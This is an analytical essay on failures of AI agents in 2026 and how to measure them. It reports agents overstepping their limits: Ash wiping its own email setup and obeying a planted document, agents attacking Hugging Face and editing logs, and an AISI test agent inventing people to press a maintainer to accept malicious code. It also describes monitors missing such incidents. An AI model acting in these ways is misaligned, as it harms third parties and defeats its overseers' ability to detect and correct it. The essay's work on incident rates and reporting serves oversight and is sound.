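Seven of the eleven cases needed only one agent and a person. In one, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email setup, which its owner had spent a long time installing. The email remained on the provider's server. In another, a researcher persuaded Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Four of the eleven cases, and two of the other five, involved more than one agent.

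| Case | What happened | Role of interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Endless conversation | A researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to keep answering each other, and they did so for at least nine days | Necessary, though the waste was small |
| Shared skill | Doug, which had learned to download research papers, taught Mira to do so | Helpful, and no harm followed |
| Planted rules | A researcher persuaded Ash to follow a document that he could edit. Ash then removed people from the chat server, urged other agents to shut down and sent one of them the document | Unnecessary to the removals. The attempts on other agents needed other agents as targets |
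| False accusation | A researcher posing as Ash's owner had it email a false accusation against a (made-up) person to all its contacts | Unnecessary, since Ash sent the emails alone |
| Impostor warning | An email told Doug and Mira that an impostor controlled their owner's accounts. Both rightly rejected it, and each took the other's agreement as support | No harm, but the agreement added confidence without an independent check |
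| Suspicious request | Mira carried out a researcher's file request that Doug had refused. Doug warned Mira, which then adopted a stricter policy | Reduced the risk |

Shapira and colleagues argue that individual failures compound when agents interact and that new kinds of failure emerge. Their cases support this only in part. The endless conversation used about 60,000 tokens, which is less text than most novels. In the case of the planted rules, Ash sent the document to another agent without being asked. This could have started a cascade, but the paper describes no harmful act by the agent that received it. When another researcher tried to make an agent broadcast a message that would have made its readers spread it too, the agent refused every version.

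The impostor warning better illustrates a danger specific to groups. Doug and Mira both checked the story by asking their owner's chat account, the account the email described as stolen. If the email had been true, the thief would have reassured them both. Two agents that use the same faulty check are hardly safer than one, yet each treated the other's agreement as a second opinion. The suspicious request had the opposite result because Doug and Mira responded differently, although they ran on the same model.

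People started most of the agents' actions in this experiment. The agents rarely used the scheduled routines that would have let them act unprompted, and those routines often broke down. The researchers staged the endless conversation after an accident in which two agents appeared to be stuck in a loop and their alarmed owner shut one down. In fact, a person had been prompting the agents every few messages to keep them writing. Outside observers of a public website are even more likely than the agents' owner to mistake human prompting for a runaway loop.

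### Moltbook

Moltbook resembles the discussion site Reddit, except that agents write the posts and comments and cast the votes. Shapira and colleagues report that 2.6 million agents registered in its first weeks. For *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) collected the site's public content from 27 January to 7 February 2026 and found only 34,905 accounts that had written a post. Nearly all comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, so long exchanges between agents were rare.

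Several public archives of Moltbook exist, and any rate calculated from the site's data depends on which one is used. Brach and colleagues' archive holds 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments, or about nine comments per post. Moltbook-Crawl covers only two more days but holds 760,000 posts and 3.08 million comments, or about four per post. The Moltbook Observatory Archive, which is still growing, holds 2.73 million posts but only 1.34 million comments, or about one for every two posts. Activity may have changed over time, but some of the collectors have probably missed a good deal of it.

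Agents on Moltbook could harm one another by passing on dangerous instructions. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) looked for such instructions in 39,026 posts from the Observatory's archive and classified 18.4% as likely to induce action. A post qualified if it contained at least one term from a list that included "use", "run", "should" and "how to". Advice to run a harmful program would count, but so would a remark that agents should be kind to one another. The figure therefore measures how often agents used the language of advice and doesn't show how much of the advice was dangerous.

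The same study provides the main evidence that agents correct one another. Posts worded as advice drew a larger share of cautionary replies than other posts, and insults were rare in both groups. Manik and Wang see this as an early form of social regulation. But they again relied on keywords, such as "unsafe" and "risky". If one agent warns others about a security hole and a second agrees that it is risky, they would count the reply as a rebuke. Their sample also contained only 5,712 comments, about one for every seven posts, so it probably missed most replies.

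Agents can also be wrong when they correct one another. The owner of the secret had asked Ash to delete the email. After Ash wrote on Moltbook about wiping its email to protect the secret, an agent from outside the laboratory put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password.

The archives contain only text, and Manik and Wang acknowledge that they don't know whether any agent carried out an instruction, so the test of necessity can't be applied to the advice. It is easier to apply to the passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet recovery phrases that Brach and colleagues found in public posts. An agent can leak a password on any public page, so the leaks themselves didn't require other agents. Interaction would have been necessary if one agent had coaxed a key out of another. Brach and colleagues cite studies that report groups of accounts working together to extract keys.

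The evidence is weaker still if people were steering the accounts. Manik and Wang treat everything in their archive as the work of autonomous agents. But one study cited by Brach and colleagues found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, which suggests that people set off much of the posting. Other studies they cite suggest that a large fraction of the 1.5 million accounts then reported may come from a single network source. People may therefore be responsible for alarming posts as well as for reassuring replies to them. If one operator runs a thousand accounts, their agreement reflects one set of instructions. The site could still be dangerous if people steer the accounts, because a person could post harmful instructions for other people's agents to follow. But such an attack would tell us little about what agents do to one another when left alone.

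People alarmed by Moltbook point first to its scale. It had tens of thousands of active accounts within two weeks, whereas a well-known earlier simulation of a society of agents had 25 agents. Studies that Brach and colleagues summarise describe agents proposing systems of government, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and urging one another to free themselves from safety rules. According to one of these studies, complex institutions and conflicts appeared within five days.

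One interpretation is that Moltbook was mostly a small number of bots repeating themselves. Brach and colleagues' data fit this fairly well. A few accounts wrote most of the posts, the vocabulary was very repetitive, and two thirds of the posts were neutral in tone. They also tested whether Moltbook could damage later AI models that learn from its text, which would be a slow way for agents to affect one another. After their most intensive training on Moltbook posts, a model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 37% to 19%, but the same training on an equal amount of Reddit text lowered it to 21%, so most of the drop had little to do with agents. Brach and colleagues lean towards calling Moltbook harmless, but they note some less likely dangers, such as what agents with access to real tools might do.

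The deflationary reading of the posts is better supported, but it doesn't settle what the agents did elsewhere after reading them. Records of that would be on their owners' computers.

### Agents at work in companies

The $24 million textbook is a commercial case in which the interaction between two pricing programs was clearly necessary to produce the price. But the programs followed fixed rules, so the case is a poor guide to how often language models, which can notice an absurd price, would fail in the same way.

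Few organisations had connected their agents by mid-2026, so we should expect few commercial incidents so far, whether or not interaction is dangerous. Companies may also not disclose the incidents they have, so a short public record is weak evidence of safety.

Interacting agents can harm companies even when the agents are not in commercial use. In OpenAI's evaluation, agents attacked Hugging Face. They also broke into computing space rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the attack. A register that covered only commercial deployments would have left out the harm to both victims.

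## From incidents to rates

By October 2026, counts of the incidents caused by AI agents differed widely. METR's report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga writes that four developers disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised action between July and October, and puts the real number at more than 80.

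None of these totals is a rate, so none can show how dangerous agents are or whether the danger is growing. A rate also requires a definition of one incident, a measure of exposure, and an estimate of how likely people are to notice an incident. Roughly,

recorded incidents = true rate × exposure × chance of detection.

Suppose a company detects 30% of incidents and records 12 in a million agent-hours. Its true rate is then about 40 per million agent-hours. If better monitors raise detection to 60% the next year, the company will record about 24 incidents in the same number of hours, even though its agents behave as before.

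### What counts as one incident

In spring 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 of the agents' posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). This is one incident if we count websites, roughly 17,000 if we count posts, and none if we count only what was reportable under OpenAI's original standard. The company later said it had not disclosed the episode because it did not amount to a security incident, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

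For collective failures, it makes sense to count actions as one incident if one influenced another or the same trigger caused them all. The attack on Hugging Face would then be one incident with about 700 participants. Counting it as 700 incidents would confuse how often failures start with how far they spread.

### Choosing a denominator

In a hypothetical example, a company's AI agents interact with one another, and its incidents rise from 10 in one quarter to 40 in the next.

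| Measure of exposure | First quarter | Second quarter | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1,000 | 2,000 | Doubles, from 10 to 20 per 1,000 agents |
| Messages between agents | 1 million | 4 million | Stays at 10 per million messages |
| Agent-hours | 100,000 | 800,000 | Halves, from 10 to 5 per 100,000 hours |
| Pairs of agents in contact | 5,000 | 50,000 | Falls by 60%, from 2 to 0.8 per 1,000 pairs |

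From the same records, a proponent could announce that the rate has doubled and a sceptic that it has fallen by more than half.

The right denominator depends on how the failures arise. Counting failures per agent-hour suits errors that an agent makes occasionally, regardless of what other agents do. Counting them per message suits failures in which one agent passes a bad instruction to another. The glove orders went wrong because two particular agents reacted badly to each other. Failures of that kind are better counted per pair of agents in contact, since every new pair might clash.

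Far fewer pairs of agents are in contact than could be. Doubling the number of agents from one thousand to two thousand raises the number of possible pairs from 499,500 to nearly two million, so dividing incidents by possible pairs makes almost any growing system look safer.

If nobody knows how the failures arise, whoever keeps the register can record several measures, divide the number of failures by each, and check which rate stays steady as the system grows. In the table, the rate per message stays steady, though two quarters are too few to be confident.

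Harm can also grow while the rate falls. The company had four times as many incidents in the second quarter, whichever denominator it uses. The earlier calculation for catastrophes starts from the number of failures a year, which is the rate multiplied by the exposure, so a lower rate reduces that number only if exposure grows by a smaller factor than the rate falls.

### The British tests

Incidents are rarely published with the total number of runs they came from, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has reported both. In July 2026 AISI had seven models try to break into simulated computer networks across 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into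 a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, but most came from a single sustained effort by one agent, so the number of runs is the better count. Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%. Wilson's formula, a standard way to put a 95% interval around a share *p* observed in *n* trials, is

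(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

It gives a range of about 4.5% to 14.4%.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but these weren't. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents also found and followed instructions it had left for reusing its accounts. If the 122 runs held only as much information as 40 independent ones (a number chosen for illustration), the interval would widen to between about 3% and 21%.

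These messages make the case relevant to the dispute because they show that agents nobody had connected still affected one another. However, the 8.2% covers every kind of unsanctioned action. A rate of collective failure would include only the runs in which the unsanctioned action would not have happened without another agent's messages or accounts.

The overall share also depends on which models AISI tested. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of the 10 runs, or 21% of its own 43, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, out of 35. The remaining five models took no such action in 44 runs, but by the rule of three, that is still consistent with a rate of about 7%. If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, the overall share would probably have been more than twice as high.

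None of these is a rate for products in ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The task was an attack, and faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to treat going outside the task's limits as the only way to succeed. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

To apply the figure to ordinary use, we would need to know what share of ordinary tasks resemble the test. If one in 100,000 did, and agents behaved as they did in AISI's test, those tasks would account for about 0.8 incidents per million ordinary tasks. Ordinary tasks could also go wrong in ways that a hacking test can't reveal. So the tests are good evidence that some agents cross limits fairly often under such conditions, but they provide little information about how often the conditions arise.

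### Incidents that nobody found

AISI could review all 122 of its runs, but a large developer has hundreds of millions of records, so what it finds depends on how it searches them.

In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its model, Claude, might have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) described three incidents the scan found, in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. But the scan relied on AI agents, and it missed a set of transcripts from tests in which Claude also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

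Anthropic (2026) then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Each involved a single copy of Claude working alone, so none was a collective failure.

The measured rate also depends heavily on which transcripts are searched. One of the incidents consisted of four runs against the same target, so the first scan found six runs, or one in every 23,500 transcripts. The wider search found seven runs, or one in every 69 million transcripts. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mainly because the wider search included so many transcripts in which Claude probably had no chance to attack anyone.

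Finding all four incidents again is only weak evidence that the search catches most such incidents. A search that detects 47% of them has a 5% chance of finding four out of four, since 0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like. It found in testing that one kind of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the most serious incident because it accepted Mythos 5's conclusion that the surroundings were simulated. If Claude accepted such reasoning as readily when it reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, it could have missed similar cases.

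False positives also matter at this scale. If Claude wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a million, the review would produce about nine false incidents, more than twice the number of real ones. People therefore have to check every incident that such a review flags.

OpenAI began a broader review after the attack on Hugging Face and was still working on it in late September. Meanwhile, six independent investigators identified ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used to communicate, according to a Reuters report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used public data from the US financial regulator and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) reports that the research lab Transluce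 said the same day that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. Transluce found further activity that it couldn't clearly attribute to OpenAI.

OpenAI told ITPro that it was prioritizing cases with the most severe effects on others. That makes sense for finding large incidents, which matter most for judging the tail of the distribution. But until the review reaches the smaller incidents, large ones will be overrepresented in the list, and anyone who fits a curve to it will overestimate how heavy the tail is.

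Slow discovery also distorts trends. OpenAI learned only in August that its agents had probed an Australian government website in June, according to CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*. In The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, police say Anthropic discovered on 28 September that one of its models had sent them a false tip on 18 July. A count of July incidents made at the end of August would have missed the tip, so counts for the most recent months tend to be too low. Sorting incidents by disclosure date makes recent counts too high instead. The wave of reports after July 2026 partly reflects the searches that followed the Hugging Face attack, and some of the incidents had happened months earlier.

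The share of incidents detected in ordinary use is even harder to estimate. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring*, the company's monitoring of customers' agents can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and its coverage depends on how a customer's software connects to the model. Two customers with equally safe agents could therefore report different numbers of incidents.

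### Estimating what two searches missed

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing what share of a later catch carries the mark. This method, capture-recapture, also works for incidents in a log. Suppose two teams search the same log without seeing each other's results. Team A finds 20 incidents and team B finds 15, of which 10 are also on A's list. B has found half of A's incidents, which suggests that it finds about half of all incidents. If its 15 are half the total, the total is about

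20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

The teams found 25 different incidents between them, so about five escaped both.

This works only if the incidents that A finds are no easier for B to find than any others. That is rarely true, because some incidents are more conspicuous. Suppose there are 100 incidents, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each of 20 conspicuous ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 80 quiet ones. Each team then finds about 26, and about 17 appear on both lists. The formula gives a total of 26 × 26/17, or about 40. Since the teams found 35 between them, they would conclude that they had missed about five, when they had missed 65.

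When both teams tend to miss the same incidents, the estimate is too low, so it is safer to treat it as a minimum. The teams can reduce this problem by searching in different ways. For example, one might read the agents' transcripts while the other starts from network records or outside complaints.

The formula gives 3 × 4/3 = 4 for Anthropic's two searches, which would mean that Anthropic missed nothing. This is weak evidence, because the second search followed up the first and both relied on AI to read the transcripts. METR's planned investigation could provide a better comparison. METR will have wide access to Anthropic's transcripts, and its staff could search a sample for milder incidents before they see what Anthropic found there. Transluce and OpenAI used usefully different methods, since Transluce searched the open web and OpenAI searched its own logs. However, Transluce passed some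 of its findings to OpenAI, so the two lists are no longer independent.

A company can also directly measure what share of incidents its reviewers catch by planting invented ones in its logs. If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted incidents, they catch about 80%, so the 12 real ones they find suggest a total of about 15. This estimate is reliable only if the planted incidents are as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to arrange for kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet.

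### Who has to report what

Researchers outside the companies depend on what the companies report. In their framework for designing AI incident reporting systems, Wei and Heim distinguish the systems by seven features, including their purpose, who reports, and whether reporting is compulsory. Purpose matters here because a system designed to find who was at fault may collect little that helps measure how often incidents happen.

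Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those in critical infrastructure. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) objected that the European Commission's draft guidelines on this duty assume that a single occurrence in a single system causes each incident. That assumption doesn't fit the Flash Crash, in which many trading programs reacted to one another, or the glove orders, in which each hospital's agent followed its rule and neither supplier would have had a malfunction to report. Fernández Ashman and colleagues also criticized the draft for offering no structured way for users, researchers or whistleblowers to report incidents. The German wiki episode is a good reason to add one, since outsiders made it public.

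They wrote in January 2026, when they expected the guidelines to become binding in August. In July, however, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 73 is therefore unlikely to produce many reports before those dates.

A separate EU code gives developers of general-purpose models five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Developers send these reports to the authorities, not the public. The wiki incident doesn't fit cleanly into any of these categories, so near misses like it could go uncounted even if developers comply fully.

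In the United States, the standards agency NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for "SI control incidents" on 16 October 2026. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI.) Such an incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). The agencies ask companies to share incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, and to tell the public where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

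This definition suits groups of agents better than the EU draft's does, because it allows for several agents in one incident. But it would miss the glove orders, in which no agent broke a limit. It also excludes actions that an adversary directed, so it probably wouldn't cover the planted rules that Ash sent to another agent in the laboratory experiment, even if the second agent had obeyed them. The practices are aimed mainly at training and testing, while the rate that is missing concerns agents in everyday use.

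OpenAI set out its own voluntary rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case, and the company then decides whether to publish it. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within twelve, but has set no deadline for complex ones (Gulf News, *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*). Collective failures may often be complex, since investigators have to work out which agent influenced which.

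OpenAI published six reports with the framework. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes two in which agents shared information through public websites. OpenAI chose which cases to publish, so we can't conclude that a third of such incidents involve interaction among agents. It also warns that the reports don't reflect how often misalignment occurs.

### What a useful record would contain

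Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 asked for common incident report formats and ways to trace actions across several agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agents' tools for investigators. These records would help investigators explain one agent's failure. To establish that a failure was collective, they would also need a record of how the agents were in contact and what each would have done alone.

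Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* adds that a record should keep what an agent did separate from what researchers think it intended. The logs should also be stored where agents can't edit them, since some of OpenAI's agents edited logs during the Hugging Face attack.

The table lists the minimum fields, with invented entries for the glove orders.

| Field | What it is for | Entry for the glove orders |
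|---|---|---|
| Dates of start, discovery and end | Placing the incident in the right period | Weeks 1, 11 and 12 |
| Agents, model versions and operators | Finding flaws that agents share | Ordering agents at hospitals A and B, both using the same rule |
| Each agent's task, tools and limits | Checking whether any agent crossed a limit | Order gloves, with no maximum order |
| Contacts between agents, in order | Tracing influence from one to the next | The supplier's weekly list of orders |
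| What each agent does without the others | Testing whether interaction was necessary | Returns to 100 boxes in a rerun against old records |
| Number of agents affected, and why it stopped | Measuring spread | Two, until a pharmacist corrected an order |
| Harm or near miss | Measuring severity | Surplus gloves at both hospitals |
| How people found it, and who else searched | Estimating the chance of detection | A stock check, with no second search |
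| Exposure over the same period | Calculating a rate | Two agents and one pair in contact, for 12 weeks |

Operators would have to report exposure even for periods without an incident. If only hospitals with surplus gloves filed a record, every hospital in the register would have had a failure, and the failure rate would appear to be 100%.

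## Whether different AI models fail together

Counting incidents can show how often failures start, but not how many agents fail at once, which depends on how correlated their errors are. Copies of one model share its flaws, so using models from several companies is an obvious precaution, though it helps only if those models make different mistakes.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run an ordering agent, and each agent places a faulty order on 1% of days. The correlation between two agents with the same failure rate *p* is

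*r* = (P(both fail) − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

The correlation between two agents' failures, *r*, is 0 if the agents fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. If each agent fails on one day in 100 and their failures are independent, both fail on one day in 10,000. If *r* is 0.1, both fail on about 11 days in 10,000, which still looks rare.

Across the whole population, however, a correlation of 0.1 makes a large difference. On average ten agents fail each day, whatever the correlation. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the daily number varies around that average, is

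√(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)).

When 1,000 agents average ten failures a day, the standard deviation of the daily count is about 3 if they fail independently and about 32 if the correlation between their failures, *r*, is 0.1. Independent agents rarely have more than 20 failures in a day. With a correlation of 0.1, some days must have far more than 20, because the count can't fall below zero.

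The same correlation also reduces the effective number of independent agents, which is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

When *r* is 0.1, the share of 1,000 agents that fail varies as much from day to day as it would with about ten independent agents. The equivalent number of independent agents cannot exceed 1/*r*, so adding another thousand agents would barely reduce the variation.

| Correlation between each pair | Effective number of agents, out of 1,000 | Standard deviation of daily failures |
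|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 70 |
| 1 | 1 | 99 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which a study of a few pairs could easily miss, more than triples the standard deviation.

### What pairs of agents can't show

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 hospitals, each with one ordering agent. In country A, a shared trigger makes all 1,000 agents fail on about one day in 1,000, and on every other day each agent independently has a 0.9% chance of failing. In country B, each agent independently has an 11% chance of failing on about one day in 11, and on the other days none fail.

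Both countries have a failure rate of 1%, a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of agents, and a standard deviation of 32 failures. But country A occasionally loses every agent at once, while a bad day in country B affects about 110 agents and practically never more than 150. Someone who knew only the failure rate and the correlations couldn't tell which country was in danger of a total failure.

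For three or more models, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all the models fail at once, a general result that Chen (2026) describes as classical in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model that attributes all the correlation to one common factor predicted 2.1%. Its prediction was accurate for two models but fell further short as Chen added more. An earlier version of the analysis used an unsuitable measure of correlation and put the actual rate at 32 times the prediction, rather than 2.5 times, so the size of the gap can depend heavily on how correlation is measured.

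All 18 models that Chen tested failed on the same 5 of 63 programming problems. He also gave models 79 graduate-level science questions. At least one model got each question right when he included answer options, but every model failed on 10 of them when he removed the options. When many models choose from a short list, at least one will usually pick the right answer by luck. Agents at work rarely have such a list, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often all of them would fail.

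A faulty answer key can also make every model look wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined 37 older models' answers to more than 12,000 test questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same wrong answer. For six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such cases exceptional, but a few of them among Chen's 17 problems would noticeably lower the rate Chen found.

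### How often models give the same wrong answer

Most studies compare models in pairs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used existing records of models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions. The records covered 349 models on 12,032 questions from a public Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford University's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated how often the two picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

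When two models both got a Hugging Face question wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On HELM, the average was 60%, compared with 33% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but having different suppliers did not guarantee different mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

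More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company, architecture and size. If this holds generally, models' errors will become more alike as the models improve. The models in the study date from mid-2025 or earlier, and several generations have since replaced them.

Newer evidence on this trend is mixed. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree," to 105 models, some released as late as autumn 2026, and measured how often each model's answers matched other models' answers. Over successive releases, the answers of four of the six main model families became more conventional, but those of Anthropic's newest generation became less so. The paper found no clear overall trend when it compared only models of a similar tier. The models were choosing among equally valid answers, so the results show how alike the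 models are but not how often they fail together.

Studies from 2026 that measure errors mostly find strong correlation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. The errors of different models correlated at 0.59, so 30 estimates were equivalent to only about 1.65 independent ones. Across four datasets, the correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.60 between different models and from 0.73 to 0.91 between repeated answers from one model. Using different models therefore reduced the correlation but left much of it. Errors were not detectably more similar between models of the same family than between models of different families.

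In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 questions, and their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. GPT-4o was already an old model in 2026. When models answered questions about Colombian law incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

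### Hard questions and tempting wrong answers

Claims that models agree too much depend on a null model, which predicts how often they would agree if they behaved independently. In Kim and colleagues' null model, a model that errs is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. But if one of three wrong options is so plausible that models that err pick it 80% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time, two models that err independently will agree on 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of their shared errors. That is more than the 60% on HELM, even though the two models have nothing in common except a tendency to pick the same plausible wrong option.

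Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much this matters. Nikhil Garg helped write both this paper and the one it challenges. The researchers took the answers from the same two leaderboards and added the difficulty of each question to the null model. They used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. The probability that model *j* answers item *i* correctly is

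Φ(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ),

where *θ*ⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ sets how easy the item is, *a*ᵢ is how strongly success depends on ability, and Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so the fit also captures how tempting each wrong option is. They then measured how far the models' answers still correlated after subtracting these probabilities. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

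This doesn't prove that the AI models are independent. Jo and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible null model can fit any pattern of answers. For example, a null model could include a class of questions that every AI model gets wrong. It would fit perfectly, but only because it relabels joint failure as a property of the questions.

Analysing only similar models can also hide how similar they are, because errors they all share make the questions look hard. When Jo and colleagues fitted their null model to OpenAI's models alone, the correlations among those models shrank to noise, then reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models to the fit. They found the same effect in simple programs that predict people's incomes. Forty programs of one type looked independent when analysed by themselves, but not after the researchers added programs of other types.

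The HELM result has two explanations that the data can't separate. The models may have little in common except that the same questions are hard for all of them, or they may be so similar that their shared mistakes make the questions look hard. The Hugging Face data are more informative because they include models from a wider range of developers. Those models form two clusters, which correspond more closely to who built the models than to strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that some real uniformity exists among these models. They advise researchers to justify their choice of models, questions and null model, and to repeat the analysis with other reasonable null models.

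*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) provides partial evidence on whether different models fail together. It tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of exam questions. For each pair, it used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question draws models to the same wrong answer. After accounting for this, some excess agreement remained. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, it averaged about 0.17 among pairs whose writing was most alike in structure and 0.09 among those whose writing was least alike.

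The baseline could make the excess look too large or too small. It uses each model's general error rate, so questions that are hard for every model still add to the excess. But if all 38 models share a mistake, the baseline will treat it as a property of the question, because the 36 models outside the pair being compared make it too.

### Whether the cause of a joint failure matters

One could reply to Jo and colleagues that a joint failure does the same harm whatever causes it. Suppose a company uses one model to check another, and each answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on four questions. But suppose 80 of the questions are easy and each model gets 95% of them right, while the other 20 are hard and each model gets only 20% right. If the models' errors are independent within each group, both are wrong on about 13 questions. There would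 be no excess correlation relative to a null model that includes difficulty, but the company would still have those 13 errors.

The reply is therefore right about the size of a failure. To estimate how many agents will fail on a given kind of task, we need the total correlation, whatever its source. A direct count like Chen's is even better, since it needs no null model.

The cause of the correlation matters more when someone wants to apply a result to other work. Exams mix easy and hard questions on purpose. If the correlation comes from this mixture, it will shrink in a job where the tasks are about equally hard. But if the models have all learned the same falsehood, they could fail together in any job.

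The reason models fail together also affects the remedy. If a task is simply hard, a model from another company will probably fail too, and the company using the models needs a person or a limit in ordinary code. If the models share a quirk of training, a differently trained model might catch the mistake. Some evidence suggests that variety can help a little. When Chen compared models of similar accuracy, combining answers from three different models beat combining three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

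A varied group of models can do worse than its best member when the models differ in quality. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* attributes the majority vote's shortfall to correlated errors. Weak models can also outvote a strong one when their errors are unrelated, which may explain part of the shortfall.

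Sceptics can also ask how often people would fail together on the same task. Reid and colleagues contrasted copied agents with a workforce of people who think independently, but people also share textbooks, news and habits. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors, which would make 1,000 forecasters equivalent to between three and ten independent ones. At the models' correlation of 0.77, 1,000 forecasters would be equivalent to 1.3. The models look clearly worse, though human crowds are also much less diverse than their size suggests. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different questions.

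Parikh compared models' answers with those in a published survey of American students from around 2004, which used nearly the same prompts. In 20 categories, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers. For example, "oak" made up 95% of the models' answers to "Name a tree" and 31% of people's first answers. Using one answer per model in 14 of the categories, Parikh calculated that the models' answers were as varied as if they were split evenly among 2.2 options, compared with 8.9 for people.

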